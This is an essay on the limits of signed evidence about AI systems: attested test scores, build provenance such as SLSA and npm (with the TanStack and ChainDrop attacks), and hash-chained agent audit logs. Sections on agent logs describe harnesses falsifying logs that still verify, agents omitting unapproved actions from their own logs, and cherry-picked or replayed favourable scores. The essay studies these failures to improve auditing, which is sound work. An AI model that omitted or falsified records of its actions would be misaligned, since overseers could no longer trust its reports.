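# What signed evidence about AI systems certifies and what readers infer from it

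## Signed records about AI systems and the people who rely on them

A signed record about an AI system is a digitally signed statement, such as a test score or a note of how someone built the software. Anyone can use the signature to check who signed the statement and whether it has changed since. Developers, auditors and cloud companies can use such records to show outsiders, such as regulators, insurers, business customers and ordinary users, what a system is or how it performed, so that they don't have to rely on a company's word alone. But these outsiders can conclude much more from a valid signature than it supports.

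Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge that makes signed records of AI safety tests. They loaded a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, into a hardware-isolated part of an Amazon cloud server. They then gave it 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real people had sent to a chatbot, including some attempts to trick it into misbehaving. The model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts. In their design, the hardware signs a record that links this result to the hashes (short fingerprints) of the model file and the test.

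Different people could read that one line and come away with quite different beliefs:

- A cloud engineer: nobody has altered this file.
- A security researcher: this test program really did run on this model.
- A machine-learning researcher: the model seldom gives toxic answers.
- A compliance officer: the model meets the legal requirements.
- An insurance underwriter: the risk is small enough to cover.
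- A parent choosing a chatbot for a child: this system is safe.

Schnabl and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, where they write that users can "verify interaction with a compliant AI model". Their protocol gives the user evidence that a reply came from the model with that score. Whether 2.4% is compliant depends on somebody with authority choosing the test and setting a limit. In their design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and test data beforehand, but the limit has to come from elsewhere.

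Signed test results remain uncommon. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google signs its results cryptographically, so an outsider depends on the developer to report honestly and completely. Ansari places signed evaluation results roughly five to ten years from use, which seems cautious given that the Cambridge group already has a prototype for a small model. Companies do sign other material. Anthropic and Google, for example, sign pieces of their models' intermediate reasoning, which lets Anthropic's servers recognise a passage as genuine when a customer sends it back. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a common format for testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its current release also produces unsigned files, which anyone who handles them could edit. Its designers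 plan to add hashes and signatures so that a third party can confirm that a published result belongs to the version of the agent it names. They regard this as the minimum precondition for independent auditing.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always gives 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the string begins d7a8fbb3. Changing one letter, so that "dog" becomes "cog", gives a very different string, which begins e4c4d8f3. In practice two different files never share a hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. A regulator that holds the hash of a model several gigabytes in size can later recognise that exact model without ever having had a copy of it.

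A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. To sign a record, the signer computes its hash and uses the private key to calculate a signature from that hash, which no one without the key can do. A verifier computes the hash of the received record and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it.

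Suppose the company behind the model changes one byte in its copy of the record, so that 2.4% becomes 1.4%. The verifier then computes an entirely different hash, the old signature no longer matches it, and verification fails. The verifier learns that something changed, but not which byte, or whether a cheat or a faulty disk changed it. If a bug in the test program had produced the 1.4% instead, the hardware would have signed that figure, and every later check would succeed.

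The company could also discard the old signature and sign the edited record with its own key. The new signature would verify, but only under the company's key, so the verifier has to know which key belongs to whom. The verifier can learn this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the executive director of an industry group for isolated hardware, describes a certificate as just a signed piece of information. The certificate's signer may need a certificate too, and the chain ends at a key that the verifier has decided to trust. The party or device at that end is the trust root. For the 2.4% record, it is Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which supplies the signing hardware.

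A signature does not stop a record from disappearing, or stop its owner from showing one signed version to the regulator and another to customers. An append-only public log addresses both problems. Its operator can add entries, and outsiders can detect any attempt to remove or rewrite an old one. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard from June 2026, likens entry in such a log to notarisation. The operator checks that a submission meets the log's entry rules, adds it, and returns a signed receipt proving that the entry is there. The operator does not vouch for the contents and may not even be able to read them, since the standard allows encrypted statements.

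A log also holds only what people submit to it. If a developer ran the toxicity test five times and registered only the best result, the log would contain one genuine entry and no record of the other four runs.

### Who claims, who signs, who verifies, who relies

Even the small Cambridge record involves several parties. An auditor supplies the test and a company supplies the model. The test program runs the test on the model and produces the claim, which is the score. The hardware signs the record. A verifier then checks the signature against the hardware vendor's public key and compares the measured software with a list of known good versions. The relying party is the person or body that acts on the evidence. A careful regulator may both verify the record and rely on it, while a customer who sees a green tick on a website relies on a check that somebody else may or may not have done.

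*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out standard names for these roles when the signer is a machine. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce trustworthy evidence. The paper compares this process to the use of a passport. A citizen brings a birth certificate to the passport office, which checks it and issues the passport. An immigration officer later looks at the passport, not the birth certificate. The officer also applies their own rules and can turn away someone whose passport is genuine.

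They also distinguish trustworthiness from trust, which people often confuse. Trustworthiness is a quality that a system has or lacks, whereas "trust is a choice one makes about another system". Evidence can inform that choice, but the relying party still has to make it.

A second example, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), divides the roles among more parties. It describes a design for a public agency that uses an AI model to help assess grant applications. Before the assessment starts, the processor measures the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software around them, and signs the result. A verifier independent of the agency, perhaps an audit authority or the chip maker's service, compares the signed result with a reference manifest, a list of approved hashes. When the agency adopted its policy, it signed this list and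 put it in a public log, so it cannot replace the rubric unnoticed during the assessment.

That protects applicants, but the agency wrote the list. A successful check means that the agency used the rubric it had announced. It gives an applicant no evidence about whether the rubric itself is fair.

### Three meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" causes more confusion here than any other. It has at least three distinct senses, and Bursell remarks that people in computing use it quite loosely.

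In the first sense, a machine makes the attestation, and no person has to judge anything. A chip hashes the program in its memory and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere then checks the signature and the hash. This is usually called remote attestation, and the Cambridge record is an example.

Accountants use "attest" in a different sense. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a standard from the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, covers engagements in which a certified public accountant reports on a matter for which another party is responsible. The matter can be almost anything that people can measure consistently, from a company's internal controls to the square footage of a building. The accountant has to be independent, has to judge against suitable criteria, and must not take over the role of the responsible party. That party may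 not rest its own claim solely on the accountant's work. In these engagements, a person gathers evidence and, in the fullest kind, signs an audit opinion, which is a conclusion on a stated subject, against stated criteria, for a stated date or period. A footnote in the standard notes that state accountancy laws give "attest" still other meanings.

The third sense is an organisation's signed declaration about itself, or self-attestation. One example is GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), a form from the US government's purchasing agency. The chief executive of a software company, or a designated employee, signs that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently follows a list of secure development practices. The official estimate for completing the form is three hours and twenty minutes. Nobody outside the company has to check the answers, and the declaration carries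 weight mainly because a wilfully false statement may be a crime. A company could attach an approved assessor's report instead of signing the form.

On January 23, 2026, the director of the White House budget office withdrew the requirement for federal agencies to collect these declarations. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, criticized the policy for putting compliance ahead of genuine investment in security. Agencies may still use the form.

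International standards bodies define attestation to include a company's declarations about itself as well as certificates from outsiders. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry, reproduces the 2020 wording, which defines attestation as the issue of a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. The statement is a declaration if the organisation itself issues it, and can be a certification if an independent body does. A note adds that the assurance does not by itself provide any legal guarantee. The standards bodies seem to have become a little more careful. In the 2004 version, which Electropedia's *attestation* (2013) preserves, the statement "conveys the assurance" that the requirements are met, while in the 2020 version it "is intended to convey" that assurance.

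Even specialists mix up these senses of "attestation". *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide page from the US research organisation RAND, explains isolated hardware and then defines attestation as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness. Its product list puts chip features from Intel and AMD alongside software for managing AI policies. A reader could easily conclude that a chip can certify a model's fairness. The 2026 supply-chain standard from Birkholz and colleagues gives the hardware definition followed by the standards bodies' definition, and advises people to qualify the word whenever they use it.

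### A ladder of claims

The table ranks the possible readings of the signed 2.4% record by strength. The right-hand column gives the premise a reader needs to reach each claim.

| Claim | What the reader believes about the 2.4% record | Premise the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship and integrity | AWS hardware signed this record and nobody has changed it | The private key stayed secret, and the public key really is the vendor's |
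| Origin | The tested file is a compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Someone in a position to know has tied that hash to that model |
| Execution | This test program ran on this file and produced 2.4% | The hardware isolates programs as its maker describes |
| Validity of the test | The model seldom gives toxic answers | The prompts resemble real use, and the scoring method recognises toxic answers |
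| Auditor's assurance | An independent professional stands behind a conclusion about the system | Such a person examined it, against suitable criteria |
| Legal compliance | The system meets its legal requirements | The law accepts this test and this score, and the system meets the law's other demands |
| Acceptable risk | The likely losses are small enough to bear | Someone knows how often toxic answers lead to harm, and what the harm costs |
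| Safety | The system will not do serious harm | The evidence covers every serious harm, and neither the system nor its use changes afterwards |

The signature alone supports only the first rung. Each higher rung needs a premise that the signature does not supply, and the reader has to get it from somewhere else, such as a build record, a chip maker, a statute or a history of insurance claims. Some of these premises are easy to get. For example, anyone with a copy of a public model can compute its hash and compare. Others, like the one in the last row, may be impossible for anyone to get.

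The claims are ordered by strength, but a stronger claim doesn't logically require the weaker ones. An accountant can report on a company's controls even if no chip has signed anything, and a model can be harmless even if nobody has tested it. A claim can also fail later while the weaker ones still hold. The 2026 standard from Birkholz and colleagues mentions the case of a signature that still verifies after people have found the signed information unreliable. If someone discovers next year that the toxicity scorer missed half of the toxic answers, the fourth claim in the table fails, but the signature on the 2.4% record will still verify.

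## What a valid signature establishes

The signature on the 2.4% record supports only the lowest rung of the ladder. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) built a small formal logic to check the procedures computers use to prove their identities to each other over a network. The logic tracks what each party is entitled to believe after each message, so it can show exactly where the signature's support ends. Abadi and Tuttle, in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, credited it with exposing serious errors in published procedures, but they thought it had also caused some confusion and gave it a new semantics. Three of the logic's rules are enough to analyse a signed record about an AI system.

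### Three rules

P is the reader, Q is the signer and X is a statement. "Said" and "believes" are technical terms here and apply to machines as well as people. "P believes X" means that P may act as though X is true. If the premises above the line hold, so does the conclusion below it.

$$\frac{P \mid\equiv\ \overset{K}{\mapsto} Q \qquad P \lhd \{X\}_{K^{-1}}}{P \mid\equiv Q \mid\sim X}$$

If P believes that K is Q's public key, and P sees X signed with the matching private key, then P may believe that Q once said X. The rule does not establish when Q said it, which could have been this morning or ten years ago.

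$$\frac{P \mid\equiv \sharp(X) \qquad P \mid\equiv Q \mid\sim X}{P \mid\equiv Q \mid\equiv X}$$

If P also believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange began, P may believe that Q currently believes X. P can make sure X is fresh by sending Q a new random number and asking Q to include it in the signed message.

$$\frac{P \mid\equiv (Q \Rightarrow X) \qquad P \mid\equiv Q \mid\equiv X}{P \mid\equiv X}$$

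Under the third rule, if P believes that Q has jurisdiction over X, meaning that Q is an authority on X, then P may believe X. The first two rules only give P beliefs about Q, so P needs the third to reach any conclusion about the world. Burrows and colleagues define jurisdiction so that whatever an authority believes within it is true. The truth of X therefore depends entirely on the premise that Q has jurisdiction, which cryptography can't supply.

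### The 2.4% record, line by line

Suppose a regulator receives the Cambridge record. Let X be the statement "the test program with this hash, run on the model file with that hash, returned 2.4%".

| Line | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The regulator believes that K is the public key of AWS's signing hardware | Assumption, supported by certificates |
| 2 | The regulator sees X, signed with the matching private key | The signature check |
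| 3 | The regulator believes that the hardware said X | First rule, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The regulator believes that X is fresh | Assumption |
| 5 | The regulator believes that the hardware believes X | Second rule, from lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | The regulator believes that the hardware has jurisdiction over X | Assumption |
| 7 | The regulator believes X | Third rule, from lines 5 and 6 |

Engineers know they have to work to establish lines 1 and 4, but readers assume line 6 without saying so. For this narrow X, the assumption is fairly reasonable, though it requires two authorities. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, the chip measures the loaded software, and that software passes the score to the chip as extra data. The regulator therefore has to accept the chip as an authority on which program ran, and the program as an authority on what the test returned.

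If X is "this model is safe", the derivation already fails at line 3, because the hardware signed no such statement. Before applying the rules, an analyst has to translate each raw message into a statement, and Burrows and colleagues allow a translation only if the sender must have believed the statement when sending the message. The chip would have signed either 2.4% or 24%, so neither figure can be translated as "safe". A reader who takes the record as a safety certificate has substituted a stronger statement and then assumed that the hardware has authority over it, probably without noticing either step.

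Abadi and Needham's *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* recommends that a message's interpretation depend only on its content, and that its designer be able to state that content in a plain English sentence. A website that shows a green tick for a signed test could print that sentence beside the tick.

### When a premise fails

A thief who copies a private key can sign a record that gives a toxicity rate of 0.1%. The signature verifies, and every later line follows from line 1. But line 1 is false, because "K is Q's public key" means, in this logic, that nobody except Q and those Q trusts will ever discover the private key. A reader cannot confirm that from the signature. Birkholz and colleagues ask signers to announce a compromised key clearly so that others can reject anything signed with it, but their standard does not specify how to revoke keys.

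An attacker can misuse an old signed record even when the key is secure. Burrows and colleagues found an example in a draft of X.509, the standard whose certificate format is still in use. An attacker sends Bob an old message that Alice signed. The draft doesn't require Bob to check the date, so he replies with a new random number. The attacker then gets Alice to start a separate conversation and sends her Bob's number as if it were the attacker's own. Alice signs the number and returns it. When the attacker forwards her reply to Bob, he mistakes her old message for a new one, even though all her signatures are genuine. Adding Bob's name to the last message would fix the problem.

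The published Cambridge protocols leave out replay prevention, which Schnabl and colleagues say a real system would need. The hash in the record stops a company from passing off an old score as the score of a new model, if somebody compares the hashes, but it doesn't stop the company from presenting an old, favourable score for the same model. Such scores may not be hard to get. The compressed Llama model gave toxic answers at rates of 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% on three differently configured servers, and the researchers attributed the difference to random sampling.

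A signer can also be sincere and wrong. Suppose a bug makes the test program skip every answer longer than a page. The program did return 2.4%, but the statement "the model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts" may be false. Line 6 fails for that statement, because a program with this bug is no authority on toxicity. Authority requires competence as well as good faith. In one protocol that Burrows designed, Alice invents the secret key for her conversation with Bob. The three researchers call Bob's trust in her the protocol's most dubious assumption, and explain that he is relying on her to be competent rather than to be free of malice.

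A bigger gap in the logic is that it doesn't cover malice. Burrows and colleagues deliberately exclude untrustworthy parties and assume that everyone believes what they say when they say it. This made sense for two computers setting up a connection, where the danger came from outsiders. But a developer reporting on its own product has a commercial reason to make that product look better than it is. A regulator therefore can't infer from a statement's freshness alone that the developer believes it. That inference also requires the premise that the developer is sincere.

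### Signing a model's weights

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may fill many gigabytes, so a developer can sign the model by hashing each file and signing the list of hashes. Under a rule from Burrows and colleagues, if P believes that Q said the hash of X, and P sees X, then P may believe that Q said X. They compare this to a manager who signs a subordinate's document without reading the details. Others may still hold the manager to the contents, and the arrangement works as long as the manager isn't careless. The comparison suits model weights quite well, since a developer can't check how the model will behave by reading billions of numbers.

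With the files and the signed list, a user can detect a corrupted download or an altered model posted under the original name. But weights are not a claim that the signer could be right or wrong about. The signature doesn't cover the training data or the model's behaviour, so if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the signature on the resulting weights would still verify. The signature also doesn't cover anything missing from the list, such as the instructions a chatbot company puts before every conversation, or the company's filters.

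Someone who uses a model over the internet learns even less from a signed hash. The hash rule requires P to see X, but this user never sees the files, so they have nothing to compare the hash to.

A signature on a model also doesn't cover a compressed version, which is a different file with a different hash. In the Cambridge design, the isolated hardware can compress the model and sign a record linking the two hashes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could then deploy the full model and convince others that the test of the compressed one is a valid approximation. But the signed record shows only that the compressed file came from the original. In their tests, the two models had similar toxicity rates, 2.4% and 2.6%, but on a multiple-choice knowledge test the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%. Part of that difference came from how much text each set-up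 could handle at once.

### Public logs and the limits that standards state

A public log can expose a company that shows one signed score to the regulator and another to customers, but only if both require a receipt from the same log. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept a signed statement without such a receipt. The log also shows that a record existed by a certain time, although an old record submitted today gets today's date.

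Birkholz and colleagues state that signers can make false statements, on purpose or by mistake, and that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Two organisations can register contradictory statements about the same model, and both will stay in the log, so readers have to decide whom to trust.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes the *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) for signed digital credentials such as licences and diplomas. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) lists it as a finished web standard. The data model warns that being verifiable "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein", but people who read only the word "verifiable" may never see this warning. In a working draft of the same standard, the verifier first establishes that a credential is authentic and current,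 and then judges the claims by its own rules. That is almost exactly the order of the three rules, with the last step left to the reader.

### AI audit logs and false data at capture

AI agents carry out long sequences of actions, and outsiders can often learn what happened only from a log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks organisations that deploy agents to make their logs tamper-evident. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an entry later breaks the chain from that point on.

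In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a software library of this kind by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries in 2,000 trials. The check caught all 2,000 changes, as expected from the mathematics. Nakrani states that the design assumes honest recording and does not check whether an entry is true. Somebody who controls the storage could also change an entry and rebuild the whole chain without detection, unless an outsider holds a copy of its latest hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design, lists completeness as a non-goal because some events may never reach the recorder.

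Other proposals make it easier to confuse integrity with truth. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of logs from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digitally signed), and found tamper-evident records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. The scale is useful, but a log full of false entries can earn a 3. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) remarks that valid evidence "can only originate from honest executions", but then proves a narrower theorem. In the theorem's formal game, an attacker may have the evidence generator sign any events, and wins only by producing valid evidence for an event it never submitted. An invented event therefore gets valid evidence if someone submits it to the generator.

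Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real agent in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness (the program that runs an agent's tools and also writes its log), and then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

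Logs can be incomplete without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar problem left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 unmodified runs, though each log looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

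*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an auditor who reads only an agent's log can't confirm a claim such as "a person approved every email this agent sent", however good the log's signatures are. In one possible history, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In another, it also sent *c* without approval and left *c* out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so the auditor must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the entries don't help, because they are also identical in both histories. Omission alone is enough to produce this result, since Zhao's model assumes that the agent never invents entries.

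A record from another party can help distinguish between the two histories. Zhao gives a hypothetical case in which a signed agent log verifies and shows three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four. Even then, the auditor can't be sure that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account.

Dai and colleagues built such a second record by logging, outside the harness, the messages between the harness and the model. They then compared it with the harness's own log, using rules they had fixed in advance. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a separate test, human readers who had only the harness's log flagged, by majority vote, 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. The second record is strong evidence of which messages passed between the two programs, but if a message from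 the model was false, both records will contain it.

### When a signed lie is costly

Defenders of signing can fairly reply that a signature is useful for showing who lied, and that nobody expected it to guarantee truth. A company can quietly change or delete an unsigned test score on its website, or say that an employee posted it by mistake. A signed score in a public log is much harder to disown. Birkholz and colleagues argue that transparency doesn't prevent dishonest signers but does make them accountable, which gives a signer with a reputation reason to review a statement before signing it. Signatures also protect honest signers, because nobody else can sign a false statement in the name of a signer that has kept control of its key.

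How much this deters lying depends on more than the signature. As a rough model, a lie is profitable if the gain exceeds *d* × *a* × *L*, where *d* is the chance that someone discovers the falsehood, *a* is the chance that they can then attribute it to the signer, and *L* is what the signer would lose. Signing mainly raises *a*. Suppose a false safety score is worth $1 million to a company, and exposure would cost it $20 million. If *d* is 10% and *a* is 30%, the expected loss is $0.6 million, so the lie is profitable. A signature that raises *a* to 100% raises the expected loss to $2 million, which makes the lie unprofitable. But if *d* is only 2%, the expected loss is $0.4 million even when *a* is 100%, so the lie is still profitable.

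Signing therefore deters best where someone else can find out the truth, for example by rerunning a test on a public model or comparing a log with a mail gateway, and least for claims about private models and secret test data. The Cambridge design could raise *d* a little, because it gives users a signed record linking their prompt to the model's reply and test score. A user who gets a vile answer could show a regulator that it came from the model with the 2.4% score. One such answer wouldn't refute a rate of 2.4%, but many might.

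The loss *L* has to come from outside the cryptography. Birkholz and colleagues leave liability and damage to reputation out of their standard. For the US government's self-attestation form, the loss comes from criminal penalties, but only for wilful falsehoods. A company with no reputation to protect, or one that expects to close within a year, may have little to lose.

The signature also has to identify the right party. The one on the 2.4% record identifies AWS's hardware, which would have signed a record of a rigged test just as correctly. To hold a person or company responsible for the test, a regulator would also need the auditor to sign the test code and data.

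## What a record of origin establishes

A reader of the 2.4% record may believe that the tested file is a compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the record identifies the file only by its hash. To connect that hash to Meta's model, the reader needs provenance, which is a record of the source, build system and steps that produced an artifact.

Provenance is different from quality and from integrity, which means that nobody has changed a file since someone signed it. An unbroken seal on a bottle of olive oil is evidence of integrity, and a record of the grove and mill is provenance, but the oil may have been rancid when the producer bottled it.

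Most practical experience with signed provenance comes from ordinary software. JavaScript programmers, for example, share code as packages through npm, a public registry. Anyone can read an open-source project's source code, but people install a package that somebody built from that code, and the two may not match. A maintainer's signature on the package links it to the maintainer's key, not to the source code. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) announced signed records that link a package to its source code.

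### The parts of a build record

The npm records follow a common format for signed statements about software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement has these main parts:

- The subject: the files that the statement is about, each with its hash and sometimes a name.
- The type of claim: for example, a build record or the result of a security scan.
- The content of the claim, which engineers call the predicate.

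In GitHub's example, the subject is version 1.2.0 of a package named sigstore, with a hash that begins 16bf7e5b. The type is build provenance. The content lists the source repository, the exact version of the source code (a "commit", whose hash begins 5b8c0801), the file of build instructions, and the builder, which is GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's instructions on a fresh machine.

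Software matches a statement to a file only by hash, so an attacker can't use a good file's record for a malicious file by giving it the same name. But every type of claim uses the same envelope format. If a company requires "a valid signed statement" for each package without specifying the type or the signer, a statement of any type, signed by anyone, meets the requirement.

GitHub Actions signs each record with a key made for that one job. GitHub gives the job a short-lived identity token. The job presents the token to Sigstore, a public signing service, and receives a certificate that links the new key to the job. It signs the record and deletes the key. The record then goes into a public log, npm checks the signature and the identity, and the package's web page gets a badge. Maintainers therefore have no long-lived signing key for a thief to copy, but anyone who gets the token while the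 job is running can sign as that job.

### Whom each build level asks the reader to trust

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open specification that grades how hard it is to fake a build record. Its *Build* track has three levels above Level 0, which has no requirements.

At Level 1, a record exists but may be incomplete or unsigned, and the specification describes forging it as trivial. The reader has to trust the developer and everyone who has handled the record since. Level 1 is still useful against honest mistakes, such as a release built from code that never reached the official repository.

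At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record. If anyone alters the package afterwards, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. An impostor who uploads a lookalike package can't obtain a record that points to the real project's repository. But the developers control what runs inside the build, so the reader has to trust every developer who can influence it. According to the specification, forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, "though this may be easy to perform".

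At Level 3, the platform also has to stop builds from influencing one another and keep its signing secrets away from the build's steps. The reader now trusts the platform instead of each developer. SLSA's maintainers wrote in a 2026 post that to reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers currently have to call a shared build workflow instead of writing their own, so the reader also has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

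A higher build level gives the reader a better reason to accept that the signer is an authority on what happened during the build, which is the jurisdiction premise in the logic of Burrows and colleagues. It doesn't make the signer an authority on anything else.

### The TanStack packages

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm within about six minutes, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official security advisory. All 84 versions carried valid provenance. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) reports that one of the affected packages had more than 12.7 million downloads a week.

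The attacker had proposed a change to the project from a separate copy of its code. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code, which planted tampered files in a cache of files that later builds reuse. Nearly eight hours later, a legitimate change started the release workflow, which loaded the tampered files. The attacker's code then copied the job's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish packages directly.

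*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the content of one of these records. The table covers each field, along with the subject and the type of claim.

| Field | Content | Why it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The hash of the package file | It matched the malicious file exactly |
| Type of claim | SLSA provenance, version 1 | The record did describe where a package came from |
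| Repository | TanStack/router | The job belonged to the real project, not an imitation |
| Branch | main | A legitimate change to the main branch started the job |
| Workflow | release.yml | This was the project's own release file, which the attacker had not modified |
| Builder | A GitHub-hosted machine | The job ran on GitHub's infrastructure |
| Run | 25691781302, first attempt | This run took place, and the packages appeared during it |

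The packages were still harmful. When a developer installed one, its code searched the computer for passwords and cloud service keys, sent them to the attackers, and used them to publish infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and didn't reach its customers' production systems.

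The record did not cover the contents of the cache, the outcome of the run, or whether TanStack's maintainers meant to publish anything. The project's tests had failed in that run, so the workflow skipped its publishing step.

SLSA's maintainers call the evidence accurate, and they are right about each field. But people reading it as a release record would naturally combine the fields into the stronger, false claim that TanStack's release instructions had produced and published this package.

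The malicious files gave much clearer signs of trouble. Kurmi compared a clean and a compromised version of one package and found that the compressed file had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes, mostly because of one unreadable file that was missing from the package's own list of contents. Snyk reports that automated analysis of the packages' contents flagged all 84 within six minutes of publication.

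### The dispute over Level 3

Many readers also overestimated the strength of the records. Kurmi, whose company StepSecurity discovered the attack, and Snyk both wrote that the packages carried valid Build Level 3 provenance. According to SLSA's maintainers, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

The record has no field for a level, and a valid signature looks the same at Level 2 and Level 3. Readers therefore have to infer the level from the builder's identity and what they know about how that builder isolates its jobs.

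The maintainers argue that a real Level 3 platform would have blocked this route. Such a platform must stop a build from planting files in another build's cache, reaching the platform's signing secrets, or affecting the next build's environment. The TanStack attack did all of these things. The maintainers have a stake in this argument, because a failure at Level 3 would discredit the highest build level in their specification. But their published definition does require isolation between builds and protection of signing secrets, so the argument seems sound.

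A reader who mistakenly believes that Level 3 failed may give up on build isolation, the control that was missing. But Level 3 wouldn't have fixed the misconfigured workflow that let the attacker in, a problem the maintainers put outside the scope of SLSA.

### ChainDrop and malicious source code

The maintainers also concede that Level 3 "does not ensure the source code or build configuration is well-intentioned". It shows only that the platform faithfully turned the source code into a package, so malicious source code still produces a malicious package.

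A second attack, ChainDrop, occurred on August 4, 2026. Harness' *ChainDrop npm Worm Shows Why Valid Provenance Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the security firm SafeDep's count of 2,234 poisoned versions under 444 package names. The attack reached 12 organisations in less than four hours. Legitimate build workflows produced some of the malicious packages with valid provenance, because malicious source code or workflow inputs had entered before the build began. Isolating the build would not have protected those packages.

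ChainDrop therefore supports the concession. It is good evidence that a faithful build of malicious code can happen, though poor evidence of how often it does. The malicious code could also read the memory of build machines and use stolen publishing credentials, so some packages may have had more in common with TanStack's. Harness, which sells supply-chain security tools, compiled its account from early public reports and doesn't say how many of the poisoned versions had valid provenance.

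### What further checks add

A company can start with a policy that names the source repository and builder it expects for each package. This policy blocks impostor packages and those from unusual build systems, but it wouldn't have blocked the TanStack packages, whose records contained the expected values. Snyk recommends that projects restrict publishing to a particular workflow and branch, but the stolen TanStack token came from the workflow and branch that such a rule would allow.

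Checking how the run ended would have worked better, since both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. Standard tools don't check this, but SLSA's maintainers think an alert on failed runs that published packages could have exposed the attack within minutes. A more careful attacker could presumably let the tests pass.

Signed records of source review cover the earlier stage, when code enters the repository. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels for these records. From Source Level 2 up, the system that hosts the code issues a record of each change, including who made it and which controls applied. At Source Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch. This requirement would have made the malicious source changes in ChainDrop harder, because an attacker would have had to deceive or impersonate a second person.

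But a review record shows that two authorised people agreed to a change, not that they read the code carefully. The specification recommends, but does not require, that reviewers consider security, and it lets organisations exempt trusted automated tools from review. A review record would not have helped much with the TanStack release either, because the malicious files came in through the cache, not through the reviewed code.

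Independent rebuilding would have helped in the TanStack case. A rebuilder takes the same source code, builds it on separate machines and publishes the result. Since it wouldn't have used TanStack's poisoned cache, its packages would have been clean. If a build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same file, anyone can also compare the hashes and see that the official package differs. But rebuilding ChainDrop's malicious source code would have reproduced the malicious package, and the matching hashes might even have reassured people.

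Few organisations can check all these records for every package they use. They can instead rely on a verifier that checks them and signs a short summary. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines the format, which includes the verifier's identity, the policy it applied, the time, the result (passed or failed) and the levels reached. SLSA (2025) describes a summary that rates a particular commit at Source Level 3. If a package's build record lists the same commit as its source, a policy can combine the summary with the build record.

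The reader of a summary trusts the verifier's competence and honesty instead of checking for themselves. "Passed" means the package met the verifier's policy, which may be lax. The verifier may also omit the list of records it examined, and a software producer can use a summary to keep its build details confidential. In that case the reader can't repeat the check.

The headline level is also easy to misread because it doesn't cover the packages the software depends on. In the specification's example, a package passes at Build Level 3 although one of its 13 dependencies reaches only Level 1. If the summary gives no figures for dependencies, the verifier is making no claim about them.

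### Signed lineage for AI models

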